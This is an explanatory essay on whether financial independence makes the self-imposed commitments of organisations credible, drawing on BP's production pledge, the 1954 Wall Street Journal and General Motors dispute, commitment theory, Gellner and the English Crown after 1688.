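# Whether financial independence makes the self-imposed commitments of non-state actors credible

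## What makes a promise of self-restraint believable?

A self-imposed commitment is a limit that an organisation places on its own future conduct when no law requires it to. Non-state actors, meaning organisations that are not part of a government, make many such commitments. Charities pledge to refuse certain donors, newspapers to keep advertisers out of the newsroom, armed groups to stop laying mines, and companies, including AI developers, to hold back products they judge unsafe. A commitment is credible if other people have reason to expect the organisation to keep it even when doing so is against its interests. It is enforceable if an outsider can detect and punish a breach. Opinions differ on how money affects credibility and enforceability. Some hold that an organisation with secure funds of its own can withstand pressure to break its word, others that an organisation keeps its promises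 because it depends on people who would punish a breach.

BP's promise to shrink its oil and gas business became costly to keep. In August 2020 its chief executive, Bernard Looney, told staff that he expected production to be "around 40% lower by the end of the decade". By early 2025 BP had softened this to a 25 per cent cut from 2019 levels (Fortune, 2025). It had by then underperformed Shell and Exxon, and according to Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025), pressure on it grew after news that Elliott Investment Management, an activist investor, had built a 5 per cent stake. On 26 February 2025 BP announced in *Growing shareholder value* (2025) that it would produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2030. The previous target was 2 million, and output in 2024 was 2.36 million, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and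 gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025), so BP had in effect dropped the planned cut.

Looney had worded the figure as an expectation. BP had set the target itself and had no obligation to any particular party to cut output, so it could drop the target.

### Why a promise to oneself is weak

Philosophers call this difficulty the paradox of self-release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* illustrates it with a debt. If I owe you $5, I must pay unless you waive the debt, but if I owe myself $5, I can waive it myself, so it is hard to see how the debt constrains me at all. Thomas Hobbes made the same point about rulers in 1651, arguing that a sovereign who can repeal a law whenever he likes was free of it all along, because "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in 1959. He reasoned that a duty to someone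 gives that person a right, that anyone who has a right can give it up, and that nobody can release himself from an obligation, so nobody has duties to himself. Rosati's *The Importance of Self-Promises* sets out the version for promises, in which the promiser is also the recipient and can release herself at will.

Many philosophers resist Singer's conclusion. The most popular reply, which draws on Kant, is that some duties to oneself carry no rights, so there is nothing to waive. A person cannot release herself from the duty of self-respect as she might release a debtor. This reply may preserve the moral duty, but it does little to help an outsider decide whether to rely on a promise, because nobody can demand or enforce a duty of this kind. Singer thought that a person who "promises herself" something is only expressing her resolve, and many corporate pledges do no more than that.

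Unlike a private resolution, a published pledge has an audience. Whether that makes it a promise to others depends on what the audience can do. A donor with a contract can sue for the money back, and a newspaper's reader can cancel a subscription. Someone who only read the press release can complain, but the organisation can still revise its policy at the next board meeting.

Economists call statements at the weak end of this range cheap talk. The speaker loses nothing by making such a statement and is not bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. Cheap talk can still help two people who want the same outcome to coordinate. It loses its value when the speaker would gain from being believed whether or not he meant what he said. This is often true of a promise of restraint, because the promiser gains goodwill at once and has to give something up only later.

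That gap in time creates a problem even for a promiser who is perfectly sincere. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the outset but stops being the best choice when the moment comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this arises in economic policy. In the simplest version of their model a government chooses a policy for today, π₁, and another for tomorrow, π₂. People respond with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The decision x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. Once tomorrow arrives, x₁ lies in the past, and a government that picks the best π₂ from there on has no reason to consider how the expectation of π₂ shaped x₁. A government planning from the start would have considered it, and its calculation of the best π₂ contains an extra term:

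(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The factor in round brackets is how much today's behaviour responds to tomorrow's policy. The factor in square brackets is the effect of today's behaviour on welfare, both directly and through tomorrow's behaviour. Unless one of these factors is zero, the choice that is best later differs from the plan that was best at the start.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But if the houses go up anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible thing to do. People foresee this and build, and the government builds the dams. Similarly, once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, so a promise of patent protection is worth something to inventors only if the government cannot take it back. Such promises lack credibility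 because nothing makes the later decision-maker care about expectations that people have already acted on. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem arises even when the policymaker weighs all the future consequences of each decision.

An organisation that has won recruits, customers or public trust by promising restraint is in the same position as the government after the invention. BP's reversal is a less clear-cut example because the company's standing with investors had also changed, and such a change can make a promise fail even if the original plan was consistent.

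### Giving up one's own options

The classic way to make a promise of self-restraint believable is to make breaking it impossible or unattractive in advance. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer can't prove he will stick to that limit just by saying so, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet therefore knows that he would walk away at that price.

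Schelling's buyer wants a better price and is not especially virtuous, but his device can also support a promise of restraint, provided that the penalty is for breaking the promise. The tactics in the essay's other examples can do the same. Union negotiators make themselves unable to accept a low offer by stirring up their members. A government sends its diplomats to negotiate under a law that the legislature will not be in session to change.

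Schelling also saw that such arrangements can fail, because the seller can find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. Such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to a different person, and it helps only if that person is harder to reach or has less reason to give way. One way to arrange this is to bet with many people at once, and another is to use an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. For a promise of restraint, the pressuring party is whoever can penalise an organisation for keeping its promise, and the enforcer is whoever can penalise it for breaking that promise. The commitment is worth little if the pressuring party can buy off the enforcer.

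The political theorist Jon Elster gave the practice of deliberately limiting one's own future choices its usual name, self-binding. He illustrated it with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use. The reasons, listed in the chapter *Ulysses Revisited*, are passion, changes in preference and time inconsistency. The devices are to remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it, or avoid learning that it exists. Most of these devices have counterparts in organisations. A foundation can have a charter that its trustees cannot amend, a company can sign a contract that makes it pay if it breaks a commitment, and a board can require a year's notice before any policy change takes effect.

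Elster later withdrew part of his original account. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". By 2000, Elster thought this was too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, since he also put wax in the rowers' ears.

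When an organisation outlives its founders, a strict charter limits managers whom the founders may never meet. This avoids the paradox of self-release, because the managers who want to escape the limit lack the power to lift it. But those managers never made the promise, and they have every reason to look for a way round it. Employees can be caught between the charter and the managers. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him up or the Ulysses who shouts at them to untie him.

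### Ability, motive and visibility

For a promise to be believable, the organisation making it must be able to keep it and have a motive to do so when that requires a sacrifice, and other people must be able to see whether it was kept. In practice, an organisation can easily meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a newspaper that fully intends to publish whatever it finds may go bankrupt trying, and a rich company may see no reason to keep a promise it can easily afford.

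Hobbes wrote that nothing is "more easily broken than a man's word", and that bonds get their strength from fear of what will follow if they are broken. Fear is probably not the only motive, since people also keep promises out of conviction or habit. But outsiders can see a penalty more easily than a conviction, and an organization may lose a conviction when the person who held it leaves.

Visibility matters because most penalties depend on it. Schelling observed that staking a reputation on a position works only if both the position and the final outcome are public. BP's target was fairly visible because it concerned a quantity that the company reports, but its deadline was ten years away, so nobody could have called it broken before 2030 if BP had not announced the change itself. The target lacked an enforcer with as much influence over BP's managers as its shareholders had.

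### Financial independence from whom, and for how long

Financial independence is the ability to carry on after losing any one source of money. It is always independence from a particular party, so a charity that takes no government money may still rely entirely on one family, and a company with no debts may still answer to a large shareholder. How long an organisation can carry on also matters, since one that can do without a funder for three months may not manage three years.

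The *Wall Street Journal* tested its independence in 1954, as Tofel recounts in *The Time a Newspaper Stared Down the Country's Largest Advertiser*. On 28 May the paper published the designs of the next year's cars, just before the industry's best sales month. The same day, General Motors cancelled all its advertising in the paper, through five agencies, and cut reporters off from its weekly production figures. The *New York Times* estimated that the company had been spending at least $250,000 a year in the *Journal*. General Motors gave up little by cancelling, since *Time* put its newspaper advertising for 1954 at $37.3 million and the *Journal* accounted for well under 1 per cent of that. The publisher, Barney Kilgore, refused to give editorial ground, and in July the two sides settled. General Motors denied that it had ever meant to interfere with editorial policy and resumed its advertising.

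Tofel gives the size of the threatened loss but not the *Journal*'s total revenue, so we cannot tell how independent the newspaper was of General Motors. Four measures help to answer such questions.

The simplest measure of financial independence is the share of income that comes from the largest source. Sources that are likely to act together belong in one group. The *Journal*, for example, carried only car advertising from the four biggest categories of national newspaper advertising, and Chrysler's president was as angry about the designs as General Motors was. Reserves determine how long an organization can withstand a loss of income. A hypothetical charity that spends $1 million a month, takes in the same amount, and holds $9 million it is free to use could last nine months if all its income stopped. If it lost only a donor who provides 40 per cent of its income, it would be short $400,000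 a month and its reserves would last almost two years.

For a company, cash flow after investment, meaning the cash the business brings in minus what it spends on equipment, buildings and other long-lived assets, is often a better measure of financial independence than sales. If it is negative, the company needs lenders or investors to keep going at its present pace, however fast its sales are growing. The remaining measure is the control that funders gain with their money, such as votes, board seats, vetoes, conditions on a grant or a right to call in a loan. BP depended more on its shareholders than on any of its many fuel customers, so a measure based on income alone would have missed the influence of Elliott, one of those shareholders.

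### A simple condition

The following condition is this reference's own illustration and not a result from the literature. It uses four amounts, all in the same unit:

- G is what the organisation gains by breaking its promise.
- L is the loss that the pressuring party imposes if the organisation keeps it.
- P is the penalty that enforcers impose if the organisation breaks it, including any goodwill it forfeits.
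- R is the largest loss that the organisation can survive.

An organisation that keeps its word loses L. One that breaks it gains G and pays P. Keeping is at least as good as breaking when −L ≥ G − P, which rearranges to the left-hand condition below. The right-hand one adds that the organisation must live through the loss:

P ≥ G + L and L ≤ R

The left-hand condition is about motive and the right-hand one is about ability. P must be the penalty the organisation expects, so it depends on how visible breaches are. If enforcers notice only half of all breaches, a penalty of 50 counts as 25.

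Kilgore's reasoning fits this form. According to a colleague's later account, he told the head of General Motors that he could eventually replace the advertising, but that if he gave in he would lose two of the best editors in the country and would not know where to find others. In effect, he was claiming that P was larger than L. The story is third-hand and comes through an admiring biographer, but the *Journal* also argued in print at the time that a paper that suppressed news for its advertisers would soon lose its readers.

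Suppose that G = 10, L = 30, P = 50 and R = 40. Breaking the promise would leave the organisation 40 worse off (10 − 50), while keeping it would cost 30. The promise holds because the organisation prefers to keep it and can survive the cost, which is less than R.

If the pressuring party instead supplies most of the organisation's income, L rises to 60 while everything else stays the same. The organisation would then lose 60 by keeping the promise and only 40 by breaking it, so it prefers to break it. It also could not survive keeping it, because it can withstand a loss of only 40. Larger reserves would solve only the second problem. With R at 70, the organisation could outlast the pressure, but it would still be 20 better off giving in. Finding other sources of income, so that L falls back to 30, would solve both problems, as long as the new money left P unchanged.

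## Why would money of its own help an organisation keep its word?

Having its own money reduces what an organisation loses when a funder withdraws (L) and raises the loss it can survive (R). Political theorists had the core of this idea centuries before anyone wrote about corporate pledges. They began with individual citizens, asking which of them were financially independent enough to vote and speak as they thought best.

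### Property and the independent citizen

James Harrington, an English republican, argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that political power follows the ownership of land, because whoever owns the land can feed an army. He concluded that a republic needed a permanent "agrarian law", which he defined, in an extract that the Online Library of Liberty reproduces, as one that distributes property so that neither one man nor a small group can overpower everyone else. Secure ownership was therefore not enough for Harrington, since a few very rich men would endanger his republic however independent they were.

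Eighteenth-century writers put more weight on the independence that property gave its owner. According to *The Social Conditions of Freedom*, Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined "independence" as "freedom", and Thomas Jefferson wrote that dependence "begets subservience and venality". The jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voting by arguing that men without property would fall "under the immediate domination of others". A tenant whose landlord could evict him would vote for the landlord's candidate.

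Blackstone's reasoning excluded most people from politics, and there was another way to protect voters from pressure. When Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, landlords could no longer see how their tenants had voted, so tenants were protected without being given any land. Secrecy is less useful to an organisation that has promised to restrain itself, because if it hides its conduct from whoever is pressuring it, it usually hides it from the promise's enforcers too.

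Many republicans thought that only land could make a person independent, since a merchant depends on his customers and creditors. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson took a more favourable view of trade in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767). Varty (1997) explains in *Civic or Commercial?* that Ferguson thought commerce had helped to end feudal dependence, and that wealthy citizens were often formidable opponents of oppression. Varty himself calls private property and markets a "bulwark" against the state.

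Ferguson also saw that the same wealth could have the opposite effect. People who have become rich may care mostly about staying rich, and so accept a despotism if it keeps the peace and lets trade run smoothly. Then, he wrote, "the foundation on which freedom was built, may serve to support a tyranny". Rich organisations, likewise, will not necessarily resist pressure, because wealth lets them survive larger losses but also gives whoever is pressuring them more to threaten.

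Max Weber applied the idea to politicians in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). He distinguished people who live "off" politics, and need it as a source of income, from people who live "for" politics and do not. To live for politics, Weber argued, a person needs both enough money from elsewhere and freedom from the work of earning it. A rentier, who collects income from land or securities, has both. A factory owner may be richer, but he has to run his business every day. A foundation that lives on its investments differs in a similar way from a profitable company, which has to go on winning customers however much it earned last year.

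Weber did not think private means made politicians selfless. He observed that ruling groups had always used politics to serve their economic interests as well, and that the most reckless idealism came mainly from people with no property, who had no stake in the existing order.

### From citizens to groups

In *The Civil and the Sacred*, the anthropologist Ernest Gellner (1990) described civil society as the part of society that is not the state, provided that it is large, powerful and organised. Elections and similar rules give citizens the right to replace their rulers, but Gellner pointed out that only people, groups or institutions with sufficient resources can use those rules. For example, an opposition party can make little use of its right to compete if it cannot rent a hall or print a leaflet.

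Those resources might in principle include weapons. Feudal lords had their own power bases, and the tribes of nineteenth-century Algeria could field an organised force against any prince who tried to govern them. Gellner thought that an industrial society had to do without this kind of balance. Its people need to get to work safely, and its economy is too interdependent to survive fighting between rival police forces. One agency, or one group of agencies, therefore has to control force. If groups cannot balance the state with arms, he concluded, pluralism "must have its base in either the economic or the ideological sphere, or both".

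By this reasoning, money is one possible basis for independence, and belief is another. A church or a scientific academy with few assets may be able to defy a government because people trust it. But Gellner doubted that independence could survive where the state owned the economy. Soviet managers' positions depended much more on political alliances than on how well their factories did. Yugoslavia tried to give workers control of their own enterprises. Gellner thought that if these enterprises really controlled their resources, the system would be capitalism under a new name. He thought that in practice they did not, so their independence was cosmetic.

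Gellner also gave a case in which private wealth failed to produce independence. The merchants of traditional Muslim cities lived close to tribes that might plunder them, and their only protector was the ruler. They were too frightened of the tribes to defy him, so no independent civil society grew out of their trade. The political scientist Henry Farrell warns in *What is Civil Society, and why should we care?* that Gellner's account of Muslim society is controversial. Still, it is plausible that relying on a single protector can prevent wealth from producing independence, even if this does not describe those cities.

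Farrell, writing in 2025, draws mainly on Gellner's later book *Conditions of Liberty* (1994) to explain recent attacks on independent institutions. In Hungary, he writes, Viktor Orbán's government put universities under foundations that it stacked with Orbán's allies. A foundation's assets, however large, don't protect it from a government that has chosen the people who control them. Farrell describes the Trump administration's pressure on American universities, law firms, broadcasters and non-profits as an attempt to destroy them or make them repeat the government line. Some universities and law firms are very rich, and their wealth did not stop the government from threatening them, though it may have made it easier for them to refuse.

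The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci took a less flattering view of the same kinds of institution. On Farrell's summary, he thought that private organisations, schools and cultural bodies supplied the ideas that kept the existing order in place, while the state supplied the force. He also thought that challengers could win these institutions over with years of effort. If Gramsci was right, an organisation can be free of the government and still depend on a class of donors or owners. A newspaper with a rich proprietor may investigate ministers but never the proprietor's other businesses. Gellner's argument can still explain how groups resist a state, but it gives no reason to expect the newspaper to keep a promise that its proprietor dislikes.

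### What makes a supplier powerful

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) how a supplier gains this kind of power over an organisation. Their resource dependence theory starts from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs. Each must get money, staff, materials or permits from others, who can attach conditions. A supplier's power depends on how important the resource is, how freely the supplier can decide who gets it, and how easily the organisation can find it elsewhere.

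A resource's importance to an organisation depends partly on quantity, such as the share of a charity's income that one donor provides, and partly on how badly the organisation would fare without it. Electricity may be a tiny part of an office's budget, but the office cannot work for a day without it.

A funder's power over an organisation also depends on its discretion to withhold money, which is easy to overlook. A donor who could stop paying at any time gives up most of that discretion by signing an irrevocable five-year grant. Similarly, an agency that must by law fund every school that meets certain standards has little power over a particular school, even if it provides all the school's money. The share of income from the largest source can therefore overstate an organisation's dependence.

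The last factor is the lack of alternatives. Even an essential supplier may be weak if it can be replaced quickly, as an office's stationer can. When General Motors punished the *Wall Street Journal* in 1954, it had complete discretion over both its advertising and its production figures. Kilgore believed he could eventually replace the advertising. The weekly figures brought the paper no income, but they were probably harder to replace because they came from General Motors itself.

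Organisations can change each of these factors. They can build up reserves, which makes an interruption less urgent, or find more suppliers, which makes each one easier to replace. They can reduce a supplier's discretion with a long contract or by lobbying for a law, and they can remove the problem by buying the supplier. Some invite an important supplier onto the board, hoping it will come to share their aims. This can make the supply more secure, but it gives the supplier a say in decisions, which can reduce the organisation's independence.

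Pfeffer and Salancik also argued that an organisation is more likely to give in to a supplier's demand if the supplier can see whether it has complied, and if complying would not upset other suppliers it needs. An organisation whose funders want opposite things cannot satisfy them all, but this may make it easier to refuse any one of them. Studies of charities that take government money have not always found the deference that the theory predicts.

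### What the argument leaves out

Gellner's reasoning and resource dependence theory both help to explain how an organisation can refuse other people's demands. Keeping a promise of self-restraint is different because the organisation must also resist its own temptations. Plenty of cash helps a tobacco company resist a health ministry, but it makes it just as easy for the company to abandon its own pledge not to advertise to teenagers.

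Gellner drew on a tradition that did not rely on self-restraint. Ignatieff, in *On Civil Society*, describes how eighteenth-century thinkers came to believe that people who looked only to their private interests could promote the public good, so that a commercial society could be a moral order without anyone intending it. Such a society can work if its members check one another, without any of them having to make a promise or keep it when nobody is in a position to object.

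To get from independence to promise-keeping, the argument needs two more premises. The promise must be sincere, in the sense that the organisation would keep it if nobody pressed it to do otherwise, and the main threat to the promise must come from outside. Both can be read off the condition P ≥ G + L, which is the same as:

L ≤ P − G

The right-hand side is the margin by which the organisation would prefer to keep its promise if nobody punished it for keeping it. A sincere organisation has a larger margin because it believes in its own limit and sees little to gain by breaking it, so G is small. With G = 10 and P = 50, as before, the margin is 40, and the organisation keeps its promise if new sources of income bring L below 40. Supporters of financial independence have this case in mind.

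If G is 55 because a new market has opened up that the organisation promised to stay out of, the margin is −5. The organisation will then break its word even if L is zero, so no amount of independence can save the promise. If G is 10 and L was only 5 to begin with, the promise was already safe and the extra money makes no difference. Independence matters when the margin is positive and outside pressure exceeds it.

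Outsiders cannot observe sincerity directly, and even a costly refusal is ambiguous evidence of it. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts how the AI developer Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* suggested that the company's public stance might well be worth the cost as branding. If a company keeps its word for the sake of its brand, outsiders have to ask how long customers will go on rewarding it for doing so.

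An organisation may drop a limit without any outside pressure, perhaps after a change of leadership or a tempting discovery. Likewise, nobody had to press Kydland and Prescott's government to build its dams. Companies have a further difficulty because their shareholders are neither clearly outsiders nor clearly insiders. Reserves may protect a company from a customer or a bank, but they offer little protection against shareholders with enough votes to replace the board. A large pile of cash may even attract investors who want the company to pay it out to them.

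New money also has to leave the penalty for breaking a promise in place. Often it will not, because the funder who could punish an organisation for keeping one promise may also be the one who would punish it for breaking another. Douglass North and Barry Weingast went further and argued that the English Crown's promises to its lenders became believable because it had lost its financial freedom.

### Movements that limited themselves

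Jean Cohen and Andrew Arato dealt with self-restraint more directly in *Civil Society and Political Theory* (1992). They described movements as self-limiting if they tried to change society without taking control of the state. The Polish trade union Solidarity was one of their main examples. In the Gdańsk agreement of August 1980, striking workers won the right to form independent unions. In return, they accepted the Communist Party's leading role in the state and Poland's existing alliances, and declared that the new unions would not act as a political party.

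The authorities had some reason to believe this. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and Warsaw Pact forces had ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, so any attempt by Solidarity to seize power risked an invasion. The union had no army, either. Its supporters also had a motive for restraint that did not depend on fear. Cohen and Arato thought that revolutionaries who captured the whole state had tended to destroy the independent associations through which society organised itself. A movement that existed to protect such associations would defeat its own purpose by doing the same.

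Here P was high and G was low, at least as long as the Soviet threat lasted, and wealth had very little to do with either. Solidarity's promise was believable, but it did not keep the union safe for long. The government imposed martial law in December 1981 and later banned the union. In 1989, when Moscow no longer seemed likely to intervene, Solidarity negotiated partly free elections with the government, won almost every seat it could contest, and provided the next prime minister. This is hard to call a breach, because Solidarity did it by agreement, but the limit it had set itself lasted only about as long as the Soviet threat that had made it believable.

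Gellner explains religious toleration in England in a similar way. Seventeenth-century Puritans wanted to impose their faith on everyone. They failed, but not completely, and in the stalemate that followed, most parties saw toleration as their best option. Farrell adds that being defeated but not destroyed gave the Puritans an incentive to help build a civil peace in which they could pursue their own religious aims. They were strong enough to survive and make a bargain, but too weak to do without one. Resources of their own may have helped them survive, but their restraint came from facing opponents they could not defeat.

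### Does a large company belong to civil society?

A large company may have no such opponents. Theorists disagree about what counts as civil society, and whether Gellner's argument applies to a company at all depends partly on that definition.

Gellner's *Conditions of Liberty*, as quoted in Gray's *Our Way*, defines civil society as "diverse non-governmental institutions" that are strong enough to counterbalance the state while leaving it free to keep the peace. A company seems to fit this definition. Tom Palmer, who reviewed the book for the *Cato Journal*, counted the free-market economy as an element of civil society and was disappointed that Gellner did not embrace it more warmly. Cohen and Arato instead limited civil society to families, voluntary associations, social movements and public debate, and placed firms in a separate economic sphere. Managers have to produce and sell at a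 profit, and they cannot let open-ended discussion about what is right decide everything. If that is correct, the self-restraint of a movement like Solidarity is weak evidence about what a company will do.

Gellner did not trust markets to protect civil society. Farrell quotes his warning that "a liberation of the market from political control would be catastrophic". *Our protected guardians*, a hostile review in Times Higher Education, complained that he did not explain how an unconstrained market would "disrupt everything". Varty offers part of an explanation, which is that market competition can weaken the solidarity on which associations depend. Varty also asks what can protect civil society from the market if the market is what protects it from the state.

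Resource dependence theory applies to companies as suppliers as well as customers. A firm that provides something essential, can refuse to provide it, and has few rivals has power over everyone who needs it, including governments. Gellner insisted that people must be free to join and leave the institutions of civil society. Someone who dislikes a chess club can resign, but it is much harder to do without the only supplier of a necessary service. Harrington's worry about a few very large landowners fits such a firm better than Jefferson's worry about dependent citizens.

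Some technology companies already use the language of government. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* gives the example of Meta, which in 2020 set up an Oversight Board, a private "Supreme Court" for disputes about what users may post. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked whether an elected government or unelected companies should have more power over advanced AI, according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. If a company of this kind is independent of government, the government can no longer force it to break a safety promise, but is also less able to force it to keep one.

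## When does financial independence make a promise less believable?

Many promises are believable because whoever makes them needs the people who would punish a breach. A shop that relies on regular customers has more reason to honour its guarantees than a stall that never sees the same customer twice. If an organisation has its own money and no longer needs such people, the penalty for breaking a promise (P) falls. This may outweigh any fall in the loss from keeping the promise (L), which would make the promise less believable.

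### Hostages

The economist Oliver Williamson explained how a "hostage", something the promiser stands to lose, can support a bargain. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) observed that such promises appear mainly where somebody has made a specialised investment that cannot be undone. For example, a supplier who builds a machine for one customer's product is stuck with it if the customer stops buying.

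Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) sets out a simple model of this situation. The supplier can use general equipment, which it can easily put to other uses, or special equipment, which makes the product more cheaply but is worthless for anything else. The buyer places an order, then decides whether to go through with it once he knows how much the product is worth to him.

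Suppose the special equipment costs $15 and making the product costs another $20. The product may turn out to be worth anything from nothing to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50. At that price the buyer goes ahead half the time, so the $30 margin averages $15 per order, just enough to cover the equipment.

Now suppose the buyer hands over $15 that he loses if he cancels. The supplier can cut the price to $35 and still break even. The buyer will go ahead whenever the product is worth more than $20 to him, which happens 80 per cent of the time. If it is worth $21, for example, he loses $14 by buying it at $35, less than the $15 he would forfeit by cancelling. The supplier earns $15 on each completed sale and keeps $15 on each cancellation, so it always recovers its investment. The buyer's expected gain rises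 from $12.50 to $17, after subtracting what he forfeits when he cancels.

These numbers are only an illustration, but they follow from Williamson's equations. Let v be the cost of making the product and k the cost of the equipment, both as fractions of the most the product could be worth. Without a hostage, the supplier breaks even at a price p that satisfies

p = v + k/(1 − p)

where 1 − p is the chance that the buyer goes ahead. With a hostage worth k, the price is

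p = v + k

The buyer offers the hostage out of self-interest, because making his order believable gets him a lower price. He gets the full benefit only if the hostage is worth as much as the equipment and the supplier values the hostage as highly as the buyer does.

That last requirement creates a new danger, because a supplier that would like to keep the hostage may provoke the buyer into cancelling, claim a breach on a technicality, or claim to have bought equipment that it never bought. Williamson therefore considered hostages that are precious to the giver and useless to the holder. He imagined a king who must prove his good faith by sending away one of two daughters he loves equally. The king should send the ugly one, because the other court will be less tempted to keep her. But such a hostage does not compensate the holder if the promise fails.

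A buyer's dependence on a product can serve as a hostage, just as a cash deposit can. A buyer who has built showrooms and trained mechanics for one particular product will keep ordering it in bad years, because those investments are worth little without it. Williamson concluded that suppliers will offer such a buyer a better price even if he deposits nothing.

Financial independence can make a promise less believable when a valuable relationship secures it, because the relationship is much weaker security if the promiser can easily replace it. An organisation that can find another funder within a month loses little by betraying the one it has. A cash deposit avoids this problem, since $15 is worth $15 to a rich buyer and a poor one alike. AI developers could post bonds of this kind too.

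### A king who could not do without Parliament

The best-known historical case is the English Crown. Its history helps explain how the mechanism works, but is weak evidence of how often the mechanism works for non-state actors, because the Crown was a state with powers to tax and imprison that no charity or company has.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) begins with the Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603. The king was supposed to "live on his own", paying for government from Crown lands, customs duties and other traditional income, and asking Parliament for taxes mainly in wartime. This income was too small. In 1617 the Crown took in £450,000 and spent £486,000. It sold land to fill such gaps, which reduced its later income.

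The Crown also borrowed, often by force. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. After a year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent and did not repay the lenders until 1628. It broke other promises too. James offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had dropped to £220.

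Parliament and the courts objected to much of this, and in 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing trades. The Crown got round the ban, which North and Weingast argue it could do as long as it did not depend on Parliament for revenue. In the 1630s new customs duties brought the king close to solvency, and so close to being able to govern without calling Parliament.

Medieval rulers generally paid their debts because they wanted to borrow again, but North and Weingast, drawing on work by John Veitch, note that major repudiations came when a second, usually more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale. Philip IV of France seized the wealth of the Templars, a military order, in similar circumstances. In both cases, the king had less to lose by ruining his old source of money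 because he had a new one.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, Parliament re-established its sole right to raise new taxes, limited the Crown's independent income and gained the right to audit spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. In 1694 a group of lenders formed the Bank of England, which handled the government's loans and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop payment too, so a default on old loans would have made it hard to use new ones. Many of the government's lenders belonged to the class that Parliament represented, and they now had a say in whether the government kept its promises.

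Lenders responded on a scale that surprised the government. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 per cent of national income to about 40 per cent. By 1720 it was £54 million. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first long-term loan in 1693, between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and 3 per cent in the 1730s. Because interest rates fell while the government was borrowing far more, North and Weingast infer that lenders saw much less risk.

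Poverty can also make a promise less believable. The Stuarts broke their promises largely because they were desperate for money. As part of the bargain after 1688, Parliament agreed to vote enough taxes to pay for the government, which let William fight a major war against France and removed much of the temptation to cheat. In the condition, G fell as P rose. The Crown had more money than before, but could get it only from people who would object if it defaulted.

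Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, measured the change in dependence by calculating how much of each monarch's annual income Parliament could cut off by letting taxes expire, giving less weight to later expiries. The share was about 7 per cent for James II and 69 per cent for William and Mary. Parliament had granted James most of his revenue for life, but it granted William the customs duties for six months, then six more, then a year, and later for four and five years at a time. William resisted giving Parliament control over new borrowing until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and one of these grants was nearing its end.

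Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about which penalty restrained the Crown. They stress the threat of removing the king, as Parliament had done in 1688. Cox thinks this was too dangerous and damaging a punishment for misspending, and that even cutting off funds was hard to threaten while an army was in the field. Parliament eventually found that it could demand the dismissal of the minister responsible and withhold money only if the king refused. With voluntary promises too, an enforcer who can only punish a breach by destroying the organisation may never do it, and the promiser knows this, so P may be smaller than it looks.

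### Did lenders really trust the new government more?

Interest rates do not fit this account as well as the debt does. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of war and instability. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that gave property less protection, and its rates rose and fell with Holland's. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Pincus and Robinson cite the historian Anne Murphy, who thinks the government's financial promises were no more credible after the Revolution than before.

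Cox replies that lenders respond to the risk of default mainly by limiting how much they lend, and only partly by raising the interest rate. Charging an untrustworthy king more gives him a stronger reason to default, so it is safer to offer him a small, short-term loan, or nothing. Cox therefore looks first at the amount of borrowing, and then at the rates on long-term and short-term debt separately. England had no long-term public debt before 1693, but had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. The rate on this debt fell from 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent by 1699, as one would expect if lenders charged a new borrower extra until they had seen it pay. Rates on short-term debt fell less, from about 10 per cent in the early 1690s to between 7 and 9 per cent.

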